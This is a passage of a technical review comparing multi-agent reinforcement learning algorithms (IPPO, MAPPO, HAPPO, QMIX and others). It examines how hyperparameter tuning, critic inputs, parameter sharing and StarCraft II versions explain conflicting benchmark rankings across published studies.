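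The effect is surprisingly large given their published settings. On corridor, eight parallel environments with 128 steps each and six agents give 6,144 samples per batch. IPPO passes over them once in mini-batches of 3,072, so it takes two optimiser steps. Since every ratio starts at 1, clipping can act only at the second step, and only if the first step, at a learning rate of 0.0001, changed an action's probability by more than 20%. MMM2 also has two steps per batch. If the experiment used these settings, either single steps changed the policy a lot or the unclipped version differed in some other way.

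Clipping has a larger effect when a method reuses its data heavily. Sun and colleagues trained agents for 100 epochs on their first batch and measured how far each policy moved in total variation distance, which is 1 when the old and new policies have no actions in common. With clipping at ε = 0.1, every average distance stayed below 0.2. Without clipping, the distances spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.8. But MAPPO uses only 5 to 15 epochs on SMAC.

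### Five factors in MAPPO

Yu and colleagues ran broader experiments on MAPPO, covering five factors, one of which combines epochs and mini-batches. They used SMAC, a football game, and the "particle world", a set of simple two-dimensional games.

| Factor | Compared | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value normalisation | on, off | SMAC, particle world | never hurt, often helped |
| Critic input | several mixes of local and global information | SMAC | both kinds together worked best |
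| Epochs | 5, 10, 15 | SMAC, particle world | 15 did worse on hard tasks |
| Mini-batches | 1, 2, 4 | SMAC, particle world | 1 was best on 22 of 23 SMAC maps |
| Clipping threshold ε | 0.05 to 0.5 | SMAC | 0.2 and above often did worse |
| Batch size | multiples of the usual size | SMAC, football | too small a batch did badly |

Only the first piece of advice, to normalise the critic's targets, held everywhere Yu and colleagues tried it. The advice to avoid mini-batches held almost everywhere. With four mini-batches, MAPPO solved none of the selected SMAC maps. Avoiding mini-batches differs sharply from single-agent practice, where, they say, experimenters commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and train for tens of epochs.

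Using 15 epochs especially hurt performance on MMM2 and corridor, but on the two simplest particle games every epoch count reached the same final score, and 15 reached it faster. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend up to 15 epochs for easy tasks and at most 10 for hard ones. This advice is hard to apply to a new task whose difficulty isn't yet known.

Final performance was poor when the batch size was below a critical value. Above that value, larger batches did not reliably improve final performance and could increase the number of environment steps needed to reach a good win rate, which Yu and colleagues defined as 80% or 90% on SMAC.

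**Value normalisation and value clipping.** Normalisation was critical on Spread, a particle game with returns from below −200 to 0, but value clipping may explain part of this. With ε = 0.2, value clipping discourages the critic from changing an estimate by more than 0.2 per batch. That is a reasonable step in normalised units, where it equals a fifth of a standard deviation, but in raw units a critic that starts near 0 would need about 500 batches to reach −100. If Yu and colleagues left value clipping on when they switched normalisation off, their result combines the effect of removing normalisation with the effect of clipping in raw units.

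With the clipping threshold ε set to 0.05, MAPPO learned more slowly on several maps, including MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but its final win rate was consistently high and varied less between runs. Yu and colleagues advise keeping ε "under 0.2", although their SMAC settings use 0.2 on all but three maps. Since ε controls both the policy clip and the value clip in their code, the experiment can't show which of the two benefits from a small value.

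Sun and colleagues also found that small thresholds did better on SMAC. In their tests of IPPO without value clipping, ε = 0.1 beat the larger values on all four maps. At 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. For those two maps they suggest values between 0.03 and 0.08. A value of 0.01 was too small on maps with 5 and 8 agents.

A small ε may not work best outside SMAC. *GLo-MAPPO* (2025) applies MAPPO to a drone-assisted radio network with two gateways and compares ε values of 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, of which 0.3 worked best. But it tested no values between 0.02 and 0.2, a gap that includes the range where MAPPO did well on SMAC, so the best ε for the radio network could still be 0.1.

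Yu and colleagues show most of these results as learning curves and don't state how many runs each one averages, so the exact effects on win rate are hard to extract. They do give median win rates for two versions of the critic's input that differ only in whether some features are repeated. Removing the repeats changed the median by about 3 percentage points or less on 21 of 23 maps. It added 8 points on 27m_vs_30m and 21 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, though the runs on 3s5z_vs_3s6z varied widely.

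The supplementary materials of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* also report results for parameter sharing. Giving each agent its own network lowered MAPPO's average win rate over ten maps from 94.6% to 64.0%, with six runs per map. The win rate fell by less than one percentage point on 2s3z and 1c3s5z, but from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2. Testing only on the two easier maps would have led to the conclusion that parameter sharing hardly matters.

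Some choices with large effects never appear in hyperparameter lists. When a SMAC unit dies, its agent stays in the data until the battle ends, and the code has to give the critic some input for it. Yu and colleagues tried four options and found that the best was to replace the input with zeros plus the agent's ID, which they call death masking. It clearly beat both keeping the normal input and dropping the dead agent's data. Agents are dead for about 20% of time steps on most maps, so a reimplementation of MAPPO without death masking could do much worse than the original, even with identical hyperparameters.

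### Fifteen hyperparameters and three algorithms

Researchers had already found this problem in single-agent reinforcement learning. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared TRPO with PPO, the single-agent methods that HATRPO and HAPPO extend. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that hyperparameters account for most of the observed difference between the two. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) then ran a large experimental study of such choices in single-agent methods and made recommendations. Yu and colleagues built several of these recommendations into MAPPO, and chose their five factors partly because earlier work had neglected them or because they arise only with several agents.

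Li, Mao and colleagues' study is much larger than the earlier multi-agent ones. They trained MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG (an older actor-critic method for continuous actions) on 18 tasks in four environments: robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. They varied 15 hyperparameters, changing one at a time from a single set of defaults. They tested each trained team under normal conditions, under 13 kinds of disturbance (robustness), and starting from the states those disturbances left behind (resilience).

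The study reports 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours of GPU time. The number of experiments is the product of 34 configurations, 18 tasks, 5 seeds and 27 test conditions. This implies 3,060 trained teams, so most of the experiments are repeated tests of the same teams. Only the undisturbed test condition corresponds to an ordinary benchmark score.

Three changes to the defaults helped across all three algorithms:

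- **A higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor.** Most published code sets the two equal.
- **Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU.** Both are activation functions, which transform the signal inside a network. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, while Leaky ReLU lets a little through.
- **Keeping the best saved version of a team instead of the last one.** This can hardly fail, since Li, Mao and colleagues pick the version with the best combined test score and then compare it on those same measures. It raised normal performance by 2.85% on average.

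Three standard practices hurt performance on average: parameter sharing, generalised advantage estimation (GAE, the averaging scheme that λ controls) and PopArt, which Yu and colleagues use for value normalisation. The PopArt result conflicts with their finding that value normalisation never hurts performance. More random exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO, but its effect on MADDPG depended on the task. No single actor learning rate, discount factor or network size was best in every case.

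The significance tests behind these averages are weaker than they look. For example, the test for the critic's learning rate uses 162 pairs of scores, which matches 18 tasks times three algorithms times three measures (normal performance, robustness and resilience). The three measures come from the same trained teams and often rise and fall together, so the test has far fewer than 162 independent results.

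Li, Mao and colleagues also report that hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice of algorithm on 9 of the 18 tasks. This supports tuning, but the result depends on the ranges they chose. They varied the learning rates by a factor of 100, and a bad enough learning rate can ruin any method. They compared three established algorithms, two of which are closely related. Narrowing the range of learning rates or adding a weaker fourth algorithm could have changed the count.

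Good settings did carry over to some extent. Li, Mao and colleagues chose the best combination for each task, then applied it to ERNIE, an add-on that makes training more robust, on top of the same three algorithms. Normal performance was 89% higher on average than with the default settings. This shows that the settings still work after the algorithm they were chosen for is modified, but not that MAPPO's best settings suit HAPPO.

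Li, Mao and colleagues also did not vary two settings that matter most for the disputed rankings. They fixed the number of epochs at five, and ε at 0.05 for MAPPO and 0.1 for HAPPO.

### MAPPO with separate networks on multi-agent MuJoCo

Li, Mao and colleagues repeated their tests of GAE, PopArt and parameter sharing for MAPPO on familiar benchmarks, with five seeds, because their earlier results went against common practice. In this smaller experiment, all three are on by default. The scores are average rewards and can be compared only within a row.

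| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 4x2 | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |
| SMAC 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| SMAC 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| Spread | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |

The last column shows MAPPO with a separate network for each agent, which Zhong and colleagues did not run in their MAMuJoCo comparison. It scored 41% higher than MAPPO with a shared network on Ant 4x2 and 47% higher on HalfCheetah 6x1. If the gains are similar in Zhong and colleagues' code, sharing a network seriously handicapped MAPPO and could account for all of HAPPO's "not very large" lead on most tasks.

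However, Li, Mao and colleagues didn't run HAPPO in this experiment, so it doesn't show which method is better. They also don't report the spread between runs. The returns are oddly high. Over an episode of the usual 1,000 steps, a return of 28,280 would mean that the robot runs at about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per hour. The reward scale or episode length probably differs from those in other papers. A different scale wouldn't change the percentages, but these returns can't safely be compared with HAPPO's from another paper.

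The table also shows that advice from one benchmark can fail on another. Using separate networks lowered performance on both SMAC maps but raised it on both robots. Removing GAE made little difference on SMAC but reduced the return on HalfCheetah by two-thirds. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that GAE works well on the MuJoCo robots because their rewards arrive at every step and are easy to predict, unlike those in the robot-hand tasks.

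Published sweeps of the learning rate, ε or δ on multi-agent MuJoCo seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. This gap is serious because MAMuJoCo supplies most of the evidence for sequential updates, and HAPPO's developers raised its learning rate there a hundredfold between papers. Recent papers on HATRPO-type methods do list their KL limits. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) gives one for each MAMuJoCo task, used for both HATRPO and two new variants, and *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) gives them by scenario. These lists help others repeat the experiments, but they don't show how much worse a neighbouring value would have been.

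*Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that assist people, plots the returns of IPPO and MAPPO on a task where a robot scratches a person's itch. It plots them against the learning rate and against ε, with one point for each configuration. The same plots for MAPPO and HAPPO on HalfCheetah would show whether HAPPO leads across the whole range of learning rates or only part of it.

### When settings interact

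Changing one setting at a time shows its effect only at the values chosen for the other settings. For example, Yu and colleagues report win rates for two versions of the critic's input, both after full training and after a shorter run that matches the length used for a rival method.

| Map | Full training: repeats removed / kept | Shorter training: repeats removed / kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 96.9 / 96.9 | 71.9 / 53.1 |
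| MMM2 | 90.6 / 87.5 | 51.6 / 28.1 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 / 63.3 | 75.0 / 18.8 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 / 96.9 | 81.2 / 89.1 |

On 3s5z, the two inputs perform equally well after full training, but one leads by 19 points after the shorter run. On 10m_vs_11m, the other input leads after the shorter run. An experimenter could therefore reach three different conclusions about which input to use, depending on the map and the training length.

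Epochs, mini-batches and ε should interact too. Ten epochs with four mini-batches take 40 optimiser steps per batch, while 15 epochs with one mini-batch take 15. Too many steps on old data may therefore explain why Yu and colleagues saw worse results with both extra mini-batches and extra epochs. If so, four mini-batches might do no harm with two epochs.

Sun and colleagues found that the overshoot in the agents' probability ratios grew with the number of epochs, but more slowly at ε = 0.1 than at larger thresholds. Because of this interaction, a method with a small ε may tolerate 15 epochs on a map where a method with a large ε needs five. This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues measured ratios on a single map and did not compare win rates across combinations of the two settings.

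Changing a setting can also have little effect because another setting already limits the same behavior. *MARPO* (2025) adds a second clipping rule, based on KL divergence, to PPO's usual one. Four configurations of the new rule gave almost identical learning curves, which the paper takes as a sign that the rule needs little tuning. But PPO's own ε stayed fixed, so the usual clip may have been limiting policy changes in all four cases. One of the two new settings also varied only from 0.05 to 0.10. The paper leaves a joint search over both rules to future work.

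Li, Mao and colleagues tried to measure interactions between settings with a regression. It uses the gain from each setting alone to predict the gain from each task's best combination. A weight of 1 means that a setting's gain carries over in full when other settings change too. For normal performance, the higher critic learning rate had a weight of 0.95. Leaky ReLU, one of their general recommendations, had a weight of −0.97, so the tasks where it helped most on its own tended to gain less from the combination.

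That regression is fragile. It estimates 27 weights from at most 54 combinations of task and algorithm for normal performance (18 tasks and three algorithms). Some settings also exclude one another. For example, a network can't use both Leaky ReLU and SELU as its activation function, so a low weight for one may only reflect that the other was chosen.

A grid that crosses the settings would be more reliable, but it takes more machine time. With five values each for ε and the number of epochs, changing one setting at a time takes nine configurations, while the full grid takes 25. Wang and colleagues measured three and a half hours per run for MAPPO on 3s5z. At that rate, with five runs per configuration, changing one setting at a time takes about 7 days of machine time and the full grid about 18, for one algorithm on one map.

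A ranking of algorithms could be overturned if they respond differently to the same setting. All of Yu and colleagues' ablations use MAPPO, so they can't show whether HAPPO would respond to ε or extra epochs in the same way. There is good reason to expect a difference, because a large ε in HAPPO also makes the training signal noisier for agents that update later. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the same grid for both methods and compare the best result of each.

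## Benchmark studies that tune every algorithm

Researchers who compare existing methods without promoting a new one have less reason to tune one method harder than another. Some have run a separate hyperparameter search for each algorithm before comparing them. Their results for IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX still conflict, partly because a search tunes only the hyperparameters it includes, and only for the maps it uses.

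### Nine algorithms, tuned on one map

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including five SMAC maps. They tuned each algorithm by grid search on one task per environment, with three seeds per hyperparameter combination. For SMAC, that task was the 3s5z map. They then ran each algorithm with its best settings on all the other tasks in that environment, with five seeds.

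Papoudakis and colleagues kept their SMAC search small to save computing time, and they point out that earlier papers had already published good SMAC settings for several of the methods. They fixed the learning rate at 0.0005 and searched over two layer sizes, networks with and without memory, and raw or standardised rewards. This gave eight combinations for IPPO and MAPPO, and sixteen for QMIX, whose search also covered how often its agents act at random during tests. IPPO and MAPPO always used a clipping ε of 0.2 and four epochs, so the search left out two settings that Yu and colleagues had found to matter on hard maps.

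These are the highest win rates each method reached, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 85 ± 3 |
| 3s5z | 17 ± 13 | 96 ± 1 | 94 ± 1 |
| corridor | 82 ± 25 | 68 ± 34 | 53 ± 29 |
| MMM2 | 15 ± 15 | 73 ± 7 | 89 ± 4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 72 ± 43 | 41 ± 43 | 43 ± 37 |

MAPPO averages 76%, QMIX 73% and IPPO 57%. MAPPO clearly beats IPPO on 3s5z and MMM2. IPPO scores higher on corridor and 3s_vs_5z, but the intervals there are so wide that either method could be better.

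IPPO's 17% on 3s5z is odd because IPPO was tuned on that map. Short training can't be the reason, since IPPO had 40 million steps. The cause is more likely a setting the search held fixed, such as the learning rate, or something in the code. *MARLlib* (2022), a software library, reports a similarly poor IPPO result on this map, with an average return of 14.3 against MAPPO's 19.5. That could be independent confirmation, or the two libraries could have similar settings.

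On SMAC, Papoudakis and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO for 40 million steps and QMIX for 4 million. They argue that this is fair because QMIX stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO-type methods discard each batch, and because a fast simulator generates new experience quickly. This is reasonable if computing time is the main constraint, but MAPPO's three-point lead doesn't show that it would beat QMIX with the same amount of experience.

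Papoudakis and colleagues also tuned and tested every algorithm with a separate network for each agent. MAPPO fell only from 96% to 94% on 3s5z, but from 73% to 0% on MMM2 and from 68% to 1% on corridor. QMIX declined less and overtook MAPPO on average, 48% to 39%.

The second search chose a network without memory for MAPPO, whereas the first had chosen one with memory. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Yu and colleagues' finding that separate networks hurt MAPPO on SMAC. The lack of memory made little difference on 3s5z but may have caused much of the collapse on the harder maps, which the search couldn't have detected because it used only 3s5z.

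Papoudakis and colleagues did tune the learning rate outside SMAC. On three tasks in which robots deliver shelves in a warehouse, MAPPO beat IPPO each time, by as much as 49.4 to 31.8, and QMIX delivered almost nothing. Both PPO methods did best with a learning rate of 0.0005, the highest of the three values tried, so a higher rate might have improved either method's results.

### An older baseline, retuned

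Most of QMIX's many successors relax its rule that the team's value estimate never falls when one agent's value estimate rises, and their papers report higher win rates than QMIX on SMAC. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that implementation choices had produced much of the improvement. They had noticed that QPLEX, one of the successors, outperforms QMIX in the QPLEX paper but does worse than QMIX in Peng and colleagues' paper.

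The study first changed QMIX's settings. Switching to the Adam optimiser raised its win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points. QMIX's agents start by acting at random and do so less and less over a set exploration period. Extending this period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but extending it to a million made training collapse. Widening the network's layers from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

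Hu and colleagues then retuned QMIX and competing methods on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. For QMIX-type methods, the listed values for the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, replay buffer, λ and exploration period make 576 combinations. At about nine hours per run, trying each once on both maps would take 14 months on one machine, so they presumably ran only part of the grid. For the final comparison, they trained each method for 10 million steps, with five runs per map.

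The table gives averages of the median win rates on nine hard or super-hard maps. VDN is the simple method that adds up the agents' scores, and the last three are successors to QMIX.

| | QMIX | VDN | Qatten | QPLEX | WQMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine maps | 94.3 | 90.4 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z only | 75 | 43 | 62 | 68 | 56 |
| The other eight maps | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 94.0 |

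Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms all its successors. But most of its lead over VDN and Qatten comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two maps used for tuning. On the other eight maps, VDN, which is older than QMIX, trails it by less than half a point. A safer conclusion is that the successors' reported advantage disappears after retuning.

Hu and colleagues gave VDN and WQMIX the settings they had chosen for QMIX, rather than tuning each one separately, because they found that similar settings suited all methods of QMIX's type. They also cut the size of QPLEX's mixing network by two-thirds. They shrank the critic of LICA, a policy-gradient method, from 29.7 million parameters to 389,000, and trained the method for 10 million steps, compared with 64 million in its original paper. LICA averaged 24% on the nine maps. Equalising network size and training length is one way to make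 a comparison fair, but it can mean testing a method in a form its inventors never proposed.

Hu and colleagues didn't test IPPO or MAPPO. Still, their QMIX scores weaken the evidence that PPO-type methods are better on SMAC:

| Map | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues, general settings | QMIX, Hu and colleagues, tuned on each map | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 75.8 | 90 | 90 | 89.1 |
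| corridor | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 9.4 | 84 | 93 | 88.3 |

When Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX on each map, it reached win rates of 100% on MMM2 and 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, compared with 90.6% and 84.4% for Yu and colleagues' MAPPO. These leads are not reliable, because Hu and colleagues used a newer version of the game and reported QMIX's best median. But they make it hard to argue that MAPPO is the stronger method.

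Yu and colleagues described their QMIX search as equal in size to MAPPO's, but the QMIX search left out the optimiser, the exploration period and the layer width, the settings that produced the large gains for Hu and colleagues. A comparison can therefore be unequal even when the searches are the same size, if one search omits the settings that matter most for its algorithm.

Training length may have had a similar effect, since QMIX reached 92.2% on 6h_vs_8z in Zhong and colleagues' longer runs of 40 million steps. Hu and colleagues came close to that score in 10 million steps with a longer exploration period, so QMIX's failure on this map was not inherent to the algorithm.

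### IPPO against MAPPO

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found IPPO far ahead of MAPPO on SMAC, Yu and colleagues found them nearly level, and Papoudakis and colleagues found MAPPO ahead on average. A 2024 post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, traces much of this disagreement to the critic's input. *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* compares the published code for IPPO and several versions of MAPPO, and gives these win rates from running it:

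| Critic's input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 27m_vs_30m | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own observation (IPPO) | 84 | 88 | 98 | 75 | 87 |
| One global state, identical for all agents | 53 | 26 | 3 | 95 | 93 |
| Global state plus the agent's own features | 85 | 89 | 100 | 94 | 90 |
| Global state plus fixed random numbers for each agent | 87 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

The post uses the name "MAPPO" only for the version that gives every agent the same global state. That version loses to IPPO on three of the five maps, including a 95-point loss on corridor, so the post concludes that MAPPO does not outperform IPPO. It classifies the last two versions as IPPO with global information.

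Yu and colleagues, however, count all three versions with global information as MAPPO. Under that definition, MAPPO beats IPPO on all five maps in the same table, but by more than three points only on 27m_vs_30m. The two sides therefore disagree more about which versions to call MAPPO than about the results, since both find that global information helps a critic that can distinguish between agents.

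The most surprising result comes from adding random numbers that carry no information about the battle and only identify each agent. Adding them is associated with a rise in win rate from 3% to 100% on corridor. All the agents share one reward, so their expected future reward from a given state should be the same, and a perfect critic would not need to tell the agents apart. The benefit must therefore come from how an imperfect critic learns. The post suggests that different estimates for different agents encourage exploration, average out errors or help assign credit, but it doesn't test these explanations separately.

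The post also does not report the number of runs, the spread of their scores or how the four versions were tuned, so unsuitable settings could explain part of the 3%. The scores for the version with the agent's own features are within a point of Yu and colleagues' published medians on at least four of the five maps, including 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where their runs varied widely. New runs would rarely come so close on so many maps, so that row may add little independent evidence for the version that Yu and colleagues recommend.

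The explanation fits the older results. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted a MAPPO score of 0% on corridor, close to the post's 3%. In Papoudakis and colleagues' code, a shared critic receives each agent's identity as well as the global state. Their MAPPO is therefore closer to the last two versions in the table, which may be why it reached 68% on corridor. Their study doesn't explain why its IPPO scored 15% on MMM2, compared with 87% in the post. Because two versions of IPPO can differ that much, a single study isn't enough to determine how much the centralised critic adds.

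The results in *MARLlib* also favour MAPPO, which has the higher return on all four SMAC maps for which the paper lists both methods. The gap ranges from 0.03 on 2s_vs_1sc to 9.3 on 3s_vs_5z.

### HAPPO away from its own benchmarks

HAPPO's developers tested it mainly on robots and SMAC. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares it with MAPPO, QMIX and eight other methods on 21 other tasks, including foraging, warehouse deliveries and cooking. On each task, every method trained for the same number of steps, with five seeds.

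| Environment | Tasks | MAPPO ahead of HAPPO | HAPPO ahead of MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Arcade and physics games | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooking | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The clearest differences between HAPPO and MAPPO are in foraging, where HAPPO collected nothing on six of the seven tasks, while MAPPO made progress on five of those six and also scored zero on the other. Some of the differences elsewhere are too uncertain to mean much. On one cooking task, for example, HAPPO scored 160 and MAPPO almost nothing, but HAPPO's margin of error was also 160.

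Papadopoulos and colleagues did not tune the algorithms. They took HAPPO's settings from its original paper, and MAPPO's and QMIX's from the defaults of EPyMARL, the library that Papoudakis and colleagues built for their benchmark. They defend this choice by citing preliminary runs in which tuning made no significant difference, and by noting that they score each method by its best policy. But scoring the best policy doesn't help if the settings prevent the agents from learning at all.

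The choice of defaults may also have favoured MAPPO. Its defaults came from Papoudakis and colleagues, who had tuned it on foraging, warehouse and particle-game tasks, whereas HAPPO's settings came from experiments on SMAC and MAMuJoCo. HAPPO was also the only method that gave each agent its own network, and Papoudakis and colleagues had found that sharing a network helps when rewards are rare, as they are in foraging. HAPPO's zeros show that its published settings don't transfer to foraging, but not how it would perform there after tuning.

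Tuning HAPPO with the same number of trials as MAPPO would take more machine time, because HAPPO took 1.5 to 4 times as long to train for the same number of steps, depending on the environment. If both algorithms were given equal machine time, HAPPO would get fewer trials.

In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) tuned HAPPO with 40 trials per task as a baseline for their own method, MAGPO, and took many other settings from an existing library, Mava. In MAGPO, a central policy that chooses actions one agent at a time guides the separate policies that the agents will use on their own. They report that MAGPO consistently beat strong baselines of the MAPPO and HAPPO type across 43 tasks.

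They also write that methods like HAPPO cannot exploit parameter sharing. That is too strong, since both Wang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues ran HAPPO with a shared network, although its theory assumes separate ones.

### Shared code and automatic search

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in code, which a common library can remove. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) describes the field as facing a reproducibility crisis. Its library runs different algorithms, network types and tasks from one set of configuration files and reports the results in a standard form. If MAPPO and IPPO run on the same code, a hidden difference such as the treatment of dead agents is less likely to determine the result. But the experimenter still has to choose a learning rate for each, and a shared default can suit one better than the other.

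*JaxMARL* (2023) makes the search faster. It includes IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX, and introduces SMAX, an approximate copy of SMAC that runs on a graphics card without the StarCraft II game. When many training runs share one card, SMAX trains 40,000 times as fast as the SMAC equivalent. If the whole speed-up applied, Yu and colleagues' full MAPPO grid would take about nine minutes on SMAX, instead of eight months on one SMAC map. However, SMAX is a different game, so the best settings and the ranking may not carry over to SMAC.

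Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Sable*, used this kind of fast environment to compare methods on 45 tasks, including tasks from SMAX and from MABrax, which divides simulated robots among several agents as MAMuJoCo does. Their new method, Sable, ranked best on 34 of them, and they published their hyperparameters and all experimental data. Sable isn't directly comparable with MAPPO or HAPPO, because its agents can use one another's observations when they act. The result is therefore evidence for Sable where agents can communicate, but it doesn't help rank methods whose agents act only on their own observations.

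Papers increasingly state how many tuning trials each method received. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) gave every algorithm 40, including MAPPO and MAT, a method that also pools the agents' observations. Its new method matched the best existing performance and ran more efficiently with many agents, a more modest claim than most papers make for new methods.

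*Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called MARS and describes its tuning budgets in more detail. It uses a search program that proposes new settings based on earlier results. Each trial trains with five fixed seeds and averages the return over the last fifth of the evaluations. MAPPO received 40 trials and MARS 80, because MARS's separate upper and lower limits on policy change give it one more setting to tune.

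The extra trials give MARS only a small advantage by luck. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, five-run averages have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the best of 80 equally good settings would beat the best of 40 by about 0.6 points. The design also includes a version of MAPPO with separate limits and 80 trials, and versions of MARS with a single limit and 40 trials, so readers can compare MARS and MAPPO with the same number of limits and trials.

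Tuning each algorithm separately can still leave large differences in settings that the search doesn't cover. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) tunes IPPO and MAPPO separately. On one version of the cooking game, its search covers three learning rates, two values of ε and two numbers of epochs, or 12 combinations. But in its defaults for the particle games, the memoryless MAPPO collects data from 128 parallel environments, while the other three versions use 16. Over ten million steps, that MAPPO updates its policy about 610 times and the others about 4,900 times. This difference in batch size could easily affect the results more than a careful choice of ε.

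Neither of these 2026 searches includes HAPPO or HATRPO, although their tuning methods would be suitable for investigating the dispute about sequential updates.

### The order of each pair, by study

On SMAC, the results agree most for two pairs of PPO methods. MAPPO matches or beats IPPO on average whenever its critic can distinguish between agents, and HAPPO has no overall lead over MAPPO. Neither MAPPO nor QMIX is consistently better than the other, and the two most likely reasons are the range of the QMIX hyperparameter search and the length of training. A dash in the table means the study has no usable comparison of that pair.

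| Study | IPPO and MAPPO | MAPPO and QMIX | HAPPO and MAPPO | Possible reason for a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, SMAC | IPPO ahead | – | – | MAPPO scores came from another team |
| Yu and colleagues, SMAC | level | MAPPO level or ahead on most maps | – | QMIX search left out exploration and optimiser |
| Hu and colleagues, SMAC | – | QMIX level or ahead of Yu and colleagues' MAPPO | – | wider QMIX search, newer game version |
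| Papoudakis and colleagues, SMAC | MAPPO ahead on average | close, order varies by map | – | ε and epochs fixed, QMIX had a tenth of the steps |
| *MARLlib*, SMAC | MAPPO ahead | each leads on two of four maps | – | scores are returns, not win rates |
| *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, SMAC | depends on the critic's input | – | – | two definitions of MAPPO |
| Wang and colleagues, SMAC | – | – | MAPPO ahead | HAPPO shared one network |
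| Zhong and colleagues, SMAC | – | close, order varies by map | MAPPO slightly ahead | training length varied for QMIX |
| Zhong and colleagues, MAMuJoCo | – | – | HAPPO ahead | only MAPPO shared one network |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, other games | – | MAPPO ahead on 14 of 21 tasks | MAPPO ahead on 15 of 21 tasks | no tuning, HAPPO settings from other benchmarks |

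## Differences in game version, inputs and scoring

Two teams can train the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters and still report different scores, because they may use different simulator versions, give the networks different inputs, or calculate the final score from a training run differently.

### StarCraft II versions

On the code page for WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's developers warn that performance "is not always comparable between versions" of StarCraft II, which its publisher has updated many times. They ran the original experiments on version 4.6.2.69232, not the later 4.10, and tell users not to compare those results with ones from the current SMAC.

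Both versions have stayed in use. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used 4.10, while *AIR* (2024) used 4.6.2. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) both describe 4.6.2 as the harder version, though the latter predicts no significant change in the ranking of algorithms on 4.10.

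Few papers cleanly measure the difference between game versions. *RiskQ* (2023) ran its main experiments on 4.6 and added runs of MMM2 on 4.10, but shows the results only as curves. The closest thing to a measurement is a comparison of two sets of IPPO results. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who used version 4.6, reported scores 18 points lower on corridor and 24 points lower on 6h_vs_8z than Yu and colleagues did, although they trained for at least as long. *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024) lists 4.10 as the version used to evaluate MAPPO.

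These gaps fit the view that version 4.10 is easier, but the two teams also used different code and settings. The map 3s5z_vs_3s6z is an exception, since IPPO reached 90% there on version 4.6, which is higher than Yu and colleagues reported for either variant of MAPPO.

An easier game also can't explain the largest improvements in QMIX. Hu and colleagues used the newer version, and before tuning their QMIX still scored 0% on both corridor and 6h_vs_8z, and 3% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Tuning raised all three scores above 90%.

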